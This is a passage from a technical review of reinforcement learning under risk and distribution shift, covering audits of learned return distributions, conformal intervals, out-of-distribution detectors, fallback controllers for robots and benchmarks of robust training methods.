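The lack of real trade-offs also weakens the shuffle test. If nearly every true gap is zero, a large predicted gap is false wherever it falls, and there are almost no real differences for the predictions to correlate with. Even a network that ranks real risks very well could look no better than chance in these games. Prasad accepts that the games partly explain the absence of confirmations, but argues that the refutations don't depend on how much real risk there is. That argument seems right. The MinAtar results are strong evidence of false alarms but provide little evidence about missed or misplaced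 risks.

### Whether the predictions help to choose

Prasad also tested whether the learned distributions would lead to safer choices, using states from the top 2% where the two actions clearly differed in true CVaR at α = 0.1. The first figure in each cell below is how often the action with the higher predicted CVaR was truly safer, and the second is how often the action with the higher predicted mean was truly safer.

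| Safer action chosen (by CVaR / by mean) | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% / 44% | 34% / 63% | 52% / 48% |
| C51 | 65% / 71% | 28% / 56% | 36% / 57% |
| IQN | 79% / 42% | 51% / 49% | 47% / 73% |

Choosing actions by CVaR reduced QR-DQN's average loss relative to the safer action from 1.36 to 0.20 in Breakout, but increased it from 0.30 to 0.65 in Seaquest. A user has no obvious way to know in advance whether using CVaR will reduce or increase the loss in a given game.

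The samples are small. The 34% in Seaquest is 12 states out of 35, and coin flips would give a result that low about one time in 22. With nine combinations of algorithm and game, one such result would not be surprising. At α = 0.25, however, the figure was 24%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

It's also unclear how much of this is about risk. The audit confirmed no trade-offs between safety and average return, so the safer action at most of these states was probably also better on average, and accurate estimates of the mean return would have been enough to identify it. The estimated means were often wrong, and in Breakout, QR-DQN's lower quantiles were a better guide to the safer action. This is hard to reconcile with Prasad's conclusion that the network's output is uninformative.

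### Attempted repairs

Prasad tried three remedies, each with three runs per game.

The first was to train for risk. A QR-DQN agent chose its actions, and formed its training targets, by the average of the lowest quarter of its own quantiles. The audit refuted 88% to 98% of its top predictions, slightly more than for ordinary QR-DQN. Optimising the tail adds no information about whether the tail is right. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik) had already shown that this standard way of choosing actions can converge to neither of the usual forms of CVaR, one applied to the whole episode and the other applied afresh at each step. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also proves that existing methods are biased in how they optimise their risk measures. Prasad's test doesn't show whether a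 corrected training rule would do better.

The second remedy, averaging the quantiles of five networks, lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Averaging shrinks errors that differ between networks, but the average of five unrelated errors is still about 45% as large as a typical one. These five networks also learned from the same stored experience, so they may have shared some errors. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout for this agent. Confirmation depends only on the rollouts, so the agent's policy reached some states with real trade-offs, and MinAtar isn't entirely free of them.

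The third was recalibration, in which Prasad fitted the best increasing function from predicted gaps to measured ones on some of the states and tested it on the rest. In RiskyGrid, the corrected predictions kept 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. In the MinAtar games, the function reduced the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and no real trade-off remained among them. Prasad concludes that the network lacks the information, since recalibration would have corrected a simple error of scale. But where almost every true gap is zero, shrinking the predictions towards zero is the right correction, and the result would look the same whether or not the network had information about real risks.

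Prasad also trained QR-DQN directly on returns from the rollouts, and the results suggest that the networks can represent the true distributions. On states left out of this training, the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual returns fell from 2.13 to 1.12. Yet the refutation rate on those states rose from 25% to 33%. Each action's predicted distribution became more accurate, but the estimate of the small difference between two actions did not.

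### Tests by other groups

Prasad is the audit's only author, and its replications across algorithms all use the same code. The audit does not cover agents that have continuous actions, learn offline or plan with a model. It requires a simulator that can save and restore its exact state, so it can't be run on a physical robot or in a working shop. Other researchers have compared learned distributions with realised returns in different ways, mostly for a fixed policy.

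Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, tested 90% intervals taken directly from learned quantiles. In two small simulated problems, the intervals contained too few of the actual returns, even when the policy being tested had generated the data. They corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval from the size of past errors. On data held out from training, they added up the first few observed rewards, completed the return with a random draw from the learned distribution, and recorded how far the total was from the predicted mean. Intervals wide enough to contain 90% of these errors contained close to 90% of the actual returns. Using more observed rewards makes the method less dependent on the learned distribution but widens the intervals. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in these experiments, the learned part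 has a weight of only 0.33 after five steps.

This would correct low overall coverage but not the errors that Prasad found. In the simple version that Gan and colleagues tested, the interval has the same width at every state, so it can't show that one situation is riskier than another. They note that their framework also accepts error measures that would let the width vary. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a calibrated version of QR-DQN, which Prasad names as a candidate for the audit but did not test.

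*Distributional off-policy evaluation* estimates the return distribution of one policy from data that another policy collected. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, tested several methods on seven Atari games. The evaluated policy took random actions 30% of the time, and the policy that collected the data 40%. With 10,000 recorded steps, their new methods had smaller Wasserstein errors than QR-DQN and IQN in most games. Much of the difference may come from their training objective, which is minimized by the correct target distribution, but their methods also represent distributions differently. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, show in theory that their quantile method can estimate the whole distribution from as many samples as conventional methods need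 for the mean alone.

Newer networks are not necessarily more accurate than older methods. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that gradually transform random noise into samples of the return. The usual training method pairs noise and returns at random, so the same noise value may be matched with a low return in one update and a high one in the next. Sorting both sets before pairing them made the learned distributions substantially more accurate than those of an earlier network of this type. Under a fixed policy, the improved version approached the accuracy of the classical methods but did not surpass it.

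These comparisons average the error over many states. In Prasad's experiment with direct training on returns, such an average improved but the estimates were no better for comparing two actions. Low Wasserstein error is therefore weak evidence that an agent will identify the safer action.

Unlike MinAtar, some tasks have plenty of real risk. The truck agent that trained on CVaR collided far less often than the one that trained on the mean, so its learned tail was accurate enough to be useful at a blind corner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a smaller example, a shop where demand usually averages 3 units but averages 10 a fifth of the time. One IQN network learned the return distribution, and the survey compared two ways of acting on it. Using only the lowest 5% of quantiles improved the average return in the worst 5% of cases from −57.5 to −55.3 over ten runs.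 The mean return also rose slightly, from 34.9 to 36.4, though that difference could be due to chance. A cautious policy normally gives up some average return for safety, so the gain in the tail may have come from generally better orders rather than from an accurate estimate of the risk.

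## How uncertainty estimates fail under shift

Prasad's audit found false risks in the games the agents had trained on. Under shift, an uncertainty estimate can also stay low on unfamiliar inputs, or rise too little or too late. The most careful measurements of these failures come from forecasting problems without an agent. Tests on reinforcement learning agents are narrower, and most examine only whether a detector flags the shift.

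### Noticing, stating honest intervals and acting well

An agent that copes with a shift may be doing any of three things: noticing it, stating honest intervals under it, or acting well under it. The stock-ordering problem shows how an agent can do one without the others. Suppose mean demand moves from 100 to 130 in three shops:

- One shop has an alarm that compares sales with the forecast, and it soon goes off. But the shop still states its old interval, which now covers 56% of demands, and still orders 105 units.
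- Another shop states an interval of 0 to 300 every day. This covers almost every demand before and after the shift, but the shop has no alarm and also orders 105.
- A third shop always orders 135 units because its owner hates to run out. That happens to be the best order after the shift, although the shop has noticed nothing and its stated interval is wrong.

Papers often test one of these abilities and describe the result as robustness. Charpentier and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty and reward together as the environment changes more and more. They argue that no agent can generalise to every environment, so an agent's epistemic uncertainty should be high wherever its performance is poor.

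### Forecasts beyond the training range

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating load of buildings with up to 25% glazing, then tested them on buildings with 40% glazing. In one run they examined closely, the true load at 40% averaged 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre.

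Two methods based on decision trees predicted a load of 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions, and any input beyond the last division gets the prediction for the outermost region. The interval comes from the same region, so it doesn't move as the true load rises. The 95% intervals from three tree-based methods contained the true load only 2% of the time.

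Those intervals describe only aleatoric uncertainty. A model learns the scatter of outcomes from its training data, and nothing in its training makes the predicted scatter grow for inputs far from that data. The same applies to the return distributions of C51, QR-DQN and IQN, whose spread can be small even when the agent encounters a car faster than any it has met before.

An ensemble of five neural networks did better, forecasting 24.5. These networks use a common type of unit that makes their output a straight line far from the data, so they continued the trend. Members with the same architecture and data tend to continue it in similar ways. Suppose five members agree at the edge of the data and then rise with slopes of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. Ten units past the edge, their mean forecast has risen by 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.63. If the true curve levels off at the edge, the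 forecast is wrong by 10, or about 16 standard deviations.

At five units, the error would be 5 and the standard deviation 0.32. The disagreement is therefore larger for the worse forecast, but far too small in both places. Lawal and colleagues found this pattern across their datasets. Under severe shift, the median rank correlation between the ensemble's interval widths and its errors was 0.65, but its 95% intervals covered only 60% of outcomes.

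A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, had the worst central forecast at 21.9, but its interval widened. How quickly it widens depends on the *kernel*, a function that sets how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. In a test on ship engines, the default kernel covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the target, too wide to be useful. Tuning the kernel on the training conditions reduced coverage to 80% in that test but raised it from 8% to 48% for the heating forecasts.

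### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

A network can also discard the information that makes an input unusual. Suppose two sensor readings always rose and fell together in training, and the network's first layer passes on only their sum. Readings of 8 and 0 then produce the same result as readings of 4 and 4, although the first pair never occurred in training and may indicate a broken sensor. Later layers can't recover the difference, and an ensemble whose members share that first layer can't either.

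In a 2023 position paper, *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues tested an agent that steers a simulated warehouse vehicle by camera. The agent was trained with blue and dark red obstacles, then tested with green ones of different shapes. A separate network compressed and reconstructed each image, and a poor reconstruction counted as high uncertainty. In about 70 episodes, uncertainty was high in only some of the crashes, and rarely high in episodes without a crash. Some of the crashes without high uncertainty may have been ordinary driving errors rather than failures to recognise an obstacle. The test scored only the last image of each episode, so even the successful detections may have come too late for the vehicle to brake.

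Sometimes the inputs stay familiar but their meaning changes. In one test by Lawal and colleagues, models trained on data from before December 2004 estimated carbon monoxide levels from the readings of a cheap air-quality sensor. That winter, at most 1.6% of cases fell outside the earlier range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded. The ensemble's monthly coverage was between 77% and 84% from December to March. A check on the inputs alone can't reliably detect such a change.

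### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction, which Gan and colleagues used to correct an agent's return intervals, has a guarantee that ensembles lack. In a simple version, a forecaster's absolute errors on 99 past cases that it did not train on are sorted, and the next interval extends from the forecast by the 95th smallest error in each direction. If the 99 old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest old error. The guarantee holds for any forecaster, even a very poor one.

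The rank argument requires exchangeability, so it fails when mean demand moves to 130, because the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones.

Exchangeability can fail even without a shift. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated measurements of each engine. When they drew calibration cases at random from all measurements, most came from engines the model had already trained on, so its errors on those cases were misleadingly small. One method's coverage on new engines was 90%, compared with 96% when they set aside whole engines for calibration. Steps from one episode of an agent's experience also resemble each other, so calibrating on random steps instead of whole episodes would risk the same mistake.

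*Weighted* conformal prediction tries to repair the guarantee by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new conditions. The weight of an input x is

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how common it is under the new and old conditions. The new case also counts, with an error that is still unknown and could be arbitrarily large. A 95% interval is therefore finite only if the new case has at most 5% of the total weight:

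$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+\sum_j w(x_j)} \le 0.05 .$$

With 60 old cases of weight 1, a new case of weight 3 has 4.8% of the total weight and gets a finite interval. A new case of weight 4 has 6.3%, so the method returns an infinite interval, which is effectively no prediction.

The guarantee holds if the weights are exact and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it doesn't cover the winter sensor. It also doesn't cover inputs that never occurred before, because their weight is infinite.

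### Coverage as the shift becomes more severe

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and the resistance of ship hulls. They tested each method without shift, under a mild shift in which the new conditions overlapped the old, and under a severe shift. Five of the severe shifts required extrapolation beyond the training range. The other two involved the winter sensor and a new type of engine fault. They ran each test five times and tuned the methods only on data from the training conditions, as a developer would have to before deployment.

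The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals for eight of the methods. Width is a fraction of the target's full range. The rank, from 1 (best) to 11, is based on a proper score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval.

| Method | No shift | Mild | Mild, worst subgroup | Severe | Width, severe | Mean rank, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
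| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 | 5.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 | 4.9 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 | 6.0 |
| Boosted trees, noise only (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 | 7.9 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 | 4.4 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 | 6.0 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 | 5.0 |
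| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 | – |

Under mild shift, average coverage can look acceptable while coverage within subgroups is much worse. On three of the datasets, the subgroups were defined by ranges of the variable that shifted, so the subgroup with the worst coverage was often the one furthest from the training data.

Under severe shift, no method had the best score on more than two datasets, and a statistical test found no consistent difference in rank (p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, the test could detect only large differences. The kind of shift seems to matter more than the method. Average coverage across the 11 methods that always answer was 46% when the task required extrapolation and 81% for the winter sensor and the new engine fault.

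Tuning didn't help under severe shift either. Improvements on held-out data from the training conditions predicted improvements without shift (a rank correlation of 0.33) and under mild shift (0.40), but not under severe shift (0.04). This agrees with the truck experiment, where nominal tests were little help in choosing the ensemble settings.

Weighted conformal prediction kept its coverage up mainly by returning infinite intervals. It did this for 98% of cases that required extrapolation, which is the right response when the old errors provide no information about the new conditions. On severely shifted concrete data, it returned finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of these contained the true value. On small datasets, it also returned infinite intervals for many cases under mild shift, up to 76% for ship hulls. Exact weights didn't reduce this, so the cause was the small number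 of relevant old cases, not errors in the weights.

These forecasts don't affect the outcomes they predict, but a reinforcement learning agent's errors change what it observes next, so there is no reason to expect its intervals to be more reliable under shift.

### Whether an agent's uncertainty rises

Early tests on agents measured whether their uncertainty rose when the environment changed. In a 2019 obstacle-avoidance experiment by Lütjens, Everett and How, an uncertainty-aware agent handled new obstacles better than one without uncertainty estimates, but its uncertainty did not rise significantly.

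Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) proposed a common test in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the physics of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a pendulum, and corrupted the images in the game Pong. They kept the versions in which the trained policy failed, then measured how well uncertainty separated changed from unchanged conditions. Their metric was the *AUROC*, the probability that a random observation from the changed environment gets a higher uncertainty score than a random one from the original. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

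The ensemble's headline score of 0.993, for a pole four times the usual length, was the best of five trials, which averaged 0.883. On the pendulum, the ensemble's averages were only about 0.57 to 0.60. Greater damage to the image did not always produce greater uncertainty. In Pong, the ensemble's best score fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as motion blur increased and from 0.823 to 0.634 as the image became coarser. Blurred or coarse images contain less detail, which may give the ensemble's members less to disagree about.

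Later benchmarks added more realistic faults. *DEEDEE* (2025) describes tests by Danesh and Fern that include drifting sensors and wind. It also reports that Nasvytis and colleagues objected to adding fresh random noise at every step. Many real faults persist from one step to the next, so their tests carry part of each error into the next observation. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also runs its detector in the unchanged environment to count false alarms.

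Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) added a measure of delay in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft and introduced one of nine faults at step 166 of a 500-step run. Eight detectors, fitted on 30 fault-free runs, scored every step. Some scores drift upward during any landing, so the test compares each faulty run with a fault-free run at the same time step. One detector's score fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, when the comparison was matched by time step.

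The next table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each of six faults, and how many steps that detector took to raise an alarm. A delay of 334 steps means it never raised one.

| Fault | Highest AUROC | Average delay of that detector (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine command sticks | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement amplified | 0.927 | 297 |
| Amplification grows gradually | 0.869 | 326 |
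| Observations arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movement amplified only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |

Late observations are hard to detect because each one is an ordinary observation from a few steps earlier. For the four slowest rows, a detector that compares each new state with the predictions of a dynamics ensemble had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, against 0.720 for a detector based on disagreement between models. Prediction error has an advantage when an action's effect changes, because it can expose an outdated prediction on which all the ensemble members agree, but it is available only after the action.

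The same detector took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out fault-free data, so most scores during faults were higher than normal but still below the threshold. A detector based on statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) but an average delay of only 49 steps. When every movement was amplified, it took 27 steps, compared with 297 for the first detector. For triggering a fallback, the shorter delay matters far more than the small gap in AUROC.

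Mittag and colleagues present their work as a demonstration with one policy and one environment. For five of the nine faults, they altered the recording after the run, so the policy never acted on the bad data. Their results therefore concern detecting a shift and provide little evidence about acting well under it.

### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

If outcomes become known soon after each forecast, the forecaster can correct its intervals as it goes. Lawal and colleagues suggest this for the winter sensor but did not test it. The method, *adaptive conformal inference*, comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021). It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value that changes after every outcome:

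$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-e_t).$$

Here eₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the working value by 0.001.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the shift. If the working value falls to 0 or below, the interval becomes infinite and the next outcome must be a hit. If it reaches 1, the interval is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. The working value therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives

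$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the average miss rate must be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, and within 0.9 points after 10,000.

This guarantee is for average coverage over time, not for any particular day. Suppose the shop uses the method with its old calibration errors when mean demand moves to 130. Coverage immediately falls to 56% and takes about five weeks to return to 80%. To reach 90%, the working value must fall to about 0.005. One more miss then makes it negative, and the shop gets infinite intervals for the next few days. A larger step size would speed up the recovery but make the intervals fluctuate more.

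The guarantee also doesn't limit the width of the intervals. A forecaster that gave an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage. Coverage is also averaged across situations, so an agent could meet the target even if all its misses happened at blind corners.

Finally, the method requires each outcome to be observed. A shop that sells out doesn't learn what demand was, and an agent learns its return only after the episode ends, possibly in a crash. Even a perfectly adjusted interval doesn't affect the agent's behavior unless a rule uses it to choose actions.

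### Handing over control

The usual rule is to switch to a fallback controller when the uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. This reduces failures but causes interruptions, and the threshold determines the balance between them. For the power network described earlier, Zhang sets the threshold from held-out states in which the learned policy does clearly worse than a reference policy. With a 5% tolerance for missed failures, for example, the threshold would be the score that 95% of those bad states exceed. This limits missed failures among the held-out states, but it does not limit false alarms. The limit on missed failures also does not carry over to a new kind of shift, in which bad states may have lower scores.

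In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off with a simulated robot arm that had to retrieve an object from a drawer or sort objects on a cluttered table. Its policy had learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but a fallback works the same way for either kind of policy. The researchers varied the lighting, textures, camera quality and number of obstructing objects, separately and together.

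The calibrated version converted the policy's uncertainty into a probability of failure, using 200 episodes with moderate changes. Above 20%, the robot paused and looked again. Above 50%, a conventional motion planner took over. The uncalibrated version called the planner as soon as a raw uncertainty score passed a threshold, which Ghaleb and colleagues chose so that both versions would intervene about equally often under nominal conditions. All versions succeeded every time in those conditions. Under shift they differed widely:

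| Controller under shift | Success | Episodes with a collision | Interventions per episode | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 57.5% | 71.7% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Planner called only after a failure | 61.0% | 72.4% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Calibrated fallback | 77.2% | 66.9% | 11.5 | 5.1 |
| Uncalibrated threshold | 89.5% | 43.4% | 21.6 | 8.7 |

The uncalibrated threshold was better on both success and collisions, but it intervened almost twice as often. The gap in success was largest in the drawer task under changed lighting, at 97.6% for the uncalibrated threshold and 62.4% for the calibrated fallback. The calibrated fallback did better in two of the ten comparisons, both in the sorting task. With more obstructing objects, it succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the uncalibrated threshold. With all the changes combined, the rates were 85.7% and 78.4%.

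Which version is better depends on how much worse a failure is than an intervention. If only interventions and failed tasks count, the calibrated fallback is best on average when a failure is about 62 to 82 times as bad as an intervention. Above that range, the uncalibrated threshold is better. Below it, the robot should call the planner only after a failure, or not use it at all. Counting collisions as well would favour the uncalibrated threshold further.

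Calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success rates under shift from 0.30 to 0.10. This made the threshold easier to interpret, but it didn't improve how well the risk estimate separated failed from successful episodes. The AUROC was 0.946 for both the calibrated risk and the policy's raw confidence. Calibration worked worst under changed lighting, where the gap was still 0.29 and the fallback helped little. Disagreement between variants of the policy was a poor predictor of failure, with an AUROC of 0.609.

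In recordings of the policy acting alone under shift, the calibrated risk passed 50% at some point in 97% of failed episodes, so few of these failures went unflagged, but it also did so in 34% of successful ones. When the calibrated fallback was running, 64% of the remaining collision contacts occurred while the robot was pausing to look again, 28% while the planner was moving the arm, and only 8% while the policy was in control. The planner's map of the scene left out small clutter, so the planner could steer the arm into objects that weren't on the map.

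## How policies perform under shift

The robot arm called its fallback so often because its own policy failed in 42.5% of the shifted episodes. A policy that could handle new lighting or clutter would need the fallback less often. Several training methods are designed to produce such policies. Researchers usually evaluate them by freezing the trained policy, changing the environment and measuring the return.

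### The worst environment in a set

A policy is robust only with respect to a stated set of environments. A walking robot that tolerates 10% more gravity may fall over with 40% more, so a claim that it is "robust to gravity" means little until someone gives the range. Robust reinforcement learning builds the set into the objective, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, write as

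$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi;P).$$

Here 𝒫 is a set of possible transition functions, and J(π; P) is the expected return of policy π when the environment follows P. The "inf" is the lowest expected return across 𝒫, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return.

The shop that orders before it knows demand may also not know whether mean demand will stay at 100 or move to 130. Its usual order of 105 units costs 77 a day at the old mean and 160 at the new one. The order with the lowest worst-case cost is about 120.5 units, which costs 98 a day at either mean. That is 21 a day more than the usual order if the mean stays at 100, and 62 a day less if it moves to 130.

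### Training for a range of conditions

*Domain randomisation* is the simplest method. The simulator draws physical parameters such as gravity or friction from fixed ranges at the start of every training episode, so the policy has to work across those ranges. Training maximises the average return over the draws rather than the return in the worst environment. If mean demand was 130 in a tenth of the shop's simulated training data, the shop would order about 108 units and still pay 147 a day after the shift. If both means were equally common, it would order about 122, close to the worst-case answer. How well the policy is protected against a rare environment therefore depends on the distribution the designer chooses.

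*Adversarial training* searches for harmful conditions instead of drawing them at random. In RARL (2017), a second network, the adversary, learns to minimise the agent's return by pushing the simulated robot with limited forces, for example 5 newtons on the foot of a hopping robot. The two networks take turns learning. In ATLA (2021), the adversary alters the agent's observations. An adversary concentrates training on the policy's current weaknesses, but it can find only those that its pushes or false readings expose.

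Other methods train the value function on worst-case targets. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a worthless state otherwise. An ordinary training target uses the average, 9. If the uncertainty set allows the probability to be as low as 0.8, a worst-case target uses 8. RFQI, an offline method, uses worst-case targets.

An uncertainty penalty like the one in *MOPO* has a similar effect, since it amounts to assuming that outcomes will be worse than the model predicts. But it protects only against gaps in the training data, so an action that the data cover well gets almost no penalty, even if the robot's gripper pads have since worn down and the action would now fail.

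### The cost of caution

Critics of robust training object that it makes policies too cautious. If the shop owner widens the set to include a mean demand of 160, for example, the worst-case order rises to 137 units and costs about 150 a day under nominal conditions, almost twice the original 77. Worst-case value targets can add to the problem because they are usually computed using the worst transition at each step separately. A robot may then be trained for a floor that is slippery at one step and sticky at the next, although any real floor is one or the other.

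Much of this excess cost comes from the choice of set, and a narrower set reduces it. A policy can also avoid some of the cost by inferring the current environment from recent data. Suppose mean demand switches between 100 and 130 every 100 days, and the shop can observe demand even on days when it sells out. If it orders the average demand of the last ten days plus five units, it reacts late to each switch, but its average cost is about 84 a day, compared with 98 for the worst-case order and 119 for always ordering 105. Some robust agents have a memory for the same reason. ATLA-SA, an extension of ATLA, uses the last 100 steps to recognise a persistent disturbance.

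Evaluators have to measure how much return a trained policy loses by being cautious. The loss should be easiest to see when the shift is small, because the policy then hardly needs the protection that caution provides.

### How far robust training helps

Chen and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They published a library of 17 robust and six standard methods in October 2026 and tested policies under 273 changed conditions. The main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard methods under 220 of these conditions. The tasks include simulated walking robots, robot hands, mazes and vehicles. Each condition changes one factor, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction or wind. The researchers trained every method with five random seeds, then ran each frozen policy for 20 episodes per condition.

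To compare tasks, they convert the average return R̄ into a score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

For most tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert or another reference policy. The conditions have four levels of severity. For the walking robots, gravity differs from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe.

Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level of shift and 5.1 points higher at the most severe, while both groups' scores fell as the shifts intensified. This is evidence that robust methods are not overcautious in general, since their lead was largest where caution should have helped least. However, the robust group included a domain-randomised agent, DR-SAC, that had already trained on shifts of the mildest size. Its training varied the gravity, body shape and motor strength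 of walking robots by up to 10%, exactly the range of the mildest test.

Part of the lead also has nothing to do with robust training. Most robust methods modify a standard algorithm, and some started from a stronger one than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare robust methods with the algorithms they modify, where a matching version exists:

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard method |
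|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, learns a generative model of the dynamics | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The left column better measures what robust training adds. For the last two rows, its 95% confidence intervals include zero. The generative methods have the largest lead over the average standard method, but about three quarters of that lead comes from the strong algorithm they are built on.

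Even the left column may overstate how well some online methods perform. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, while PPO, the algorithm they modify, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it, but the results don't show how much PPO would have gained from the extra training.

The smaller gains offline are plausible because a fixed dataset may contain little experience that resembles the shifted conditions, and offline methods are already conservative, which may limit further gains.

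### Which shifts do the damage

Most robust methods target a particular kind of shift. Chen and colleagues checked whether these methods perform best under the shift they target, in a separate test with 44 conditions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Among online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics, which it targets, and under delayed actions, while ATLA-SA did best under false observations, which it targets, and under disturbed actions. Among offline methods, the best method varied with the source of the shift.

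They conclude that a method's claimed target doesn't fully predict its strengths. The online results support only a mild version of this, because the two leading methods won on their own targets, though surprisingly they also won elsewhere. Other methods with the same targets did worse, so the target alone is a poor guide to choosing a method. All of these results come from one robot.

The ranking of two methods can depend on how the images change, so a benchmark that tests only one kind of change can mislead. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for agents that learn from images. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the methods PIE-G and SGQN succeeded in 86% and 89% of episodes during training. After strong changes in colour, PIE-G succeeded in 60% of episodes and SGQN in 32%. After a large change in camera position, PIE-G succeeded in 16% and SGQN in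 51%.

The size of a change in the input is also a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. They scored it by how closely its movements followed a recorded demonstration. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its nominal level. Changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Under the strongest change in gravity, performance remained at 95% of its nominal level.

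*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, covers more tasks than Chen and colleagues' benchmark but fewer robust methods. In its more than sixty environments, a tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or the environment itself, either randomly or adversarially, and either constantly or occasionally. Chen and colleagues count four robust algorithms in its evaluation and 17 in their own, which also includes delays as a disturbance.

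Gu and colleagues distinguish *post-training* tests, in which the disturbance first appears after training, from *in-training* tests, in which it is present throughout and the policy can learn to handle it. Only post-training tests measure how a frozen policy responds to a shift.

Wibowo and colleagues tabulate results for PPO on a simulated running robot that show the difference. Without noise, the policy's return was 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced it to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. Adding noise of the same size to the rewards during training appeared to help, because the resulting policy scored 6,812 in a test without noise. But that score doesn't measure tolerance of a shift, because it comes from a different policy than the one in the other tests.

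### Combined shifts and hidden costs

A real machine rarely changes in only one way. Chen and colleagues tested combined shifts on the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline method, RORL. RORL is an uncertainty-aware method that penalises disagreement among ten value functions. On Hopper, the combination included changed friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy motors and a delay of one or two control steps. In a second task, where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, it included changed masses and joint damping, noisy sensors and an irregular control rate.

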